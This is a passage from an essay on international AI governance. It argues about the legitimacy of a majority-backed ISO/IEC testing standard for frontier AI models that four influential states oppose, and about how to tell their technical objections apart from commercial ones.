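That judgement gives the objectors too much power. They would cause the standard to fail by refusing to cooperate, then cite that failure as a reason to reject it. A rule against pollution does not lose legitimacy because the largest polluters refuse to follow it, even if it does less good than its supporters hoped. The 45 countries could also give developers some reason to comply by using the standard in public purchasing or making it a condition of selling in their markets.

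The four states' reasons still deserve attention, because they and their companies know more about frontier models than most states in the majority. If they show that the tests miss dangerous abilities or reject safe models, the committee should change the text, even if most states support it. If they object only that testing would delay their companies' products, the other states can weigh that delay against the risk to their own people. ISO and IEC's rule that a "no" vote needs technical reasons helps separate the two kinds of objection, though a government can present a commercial complaint in technical language.

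The majority's support also gives the standard limited legitimacy, because most of the 45 countries would bear little of the cost of delaying a model, and some might have voted without anyone who understood the tests. The majority would have a stronger case for asking the four objectors to comply if it had answered each technical objection in public and offered to help pay for the testing.
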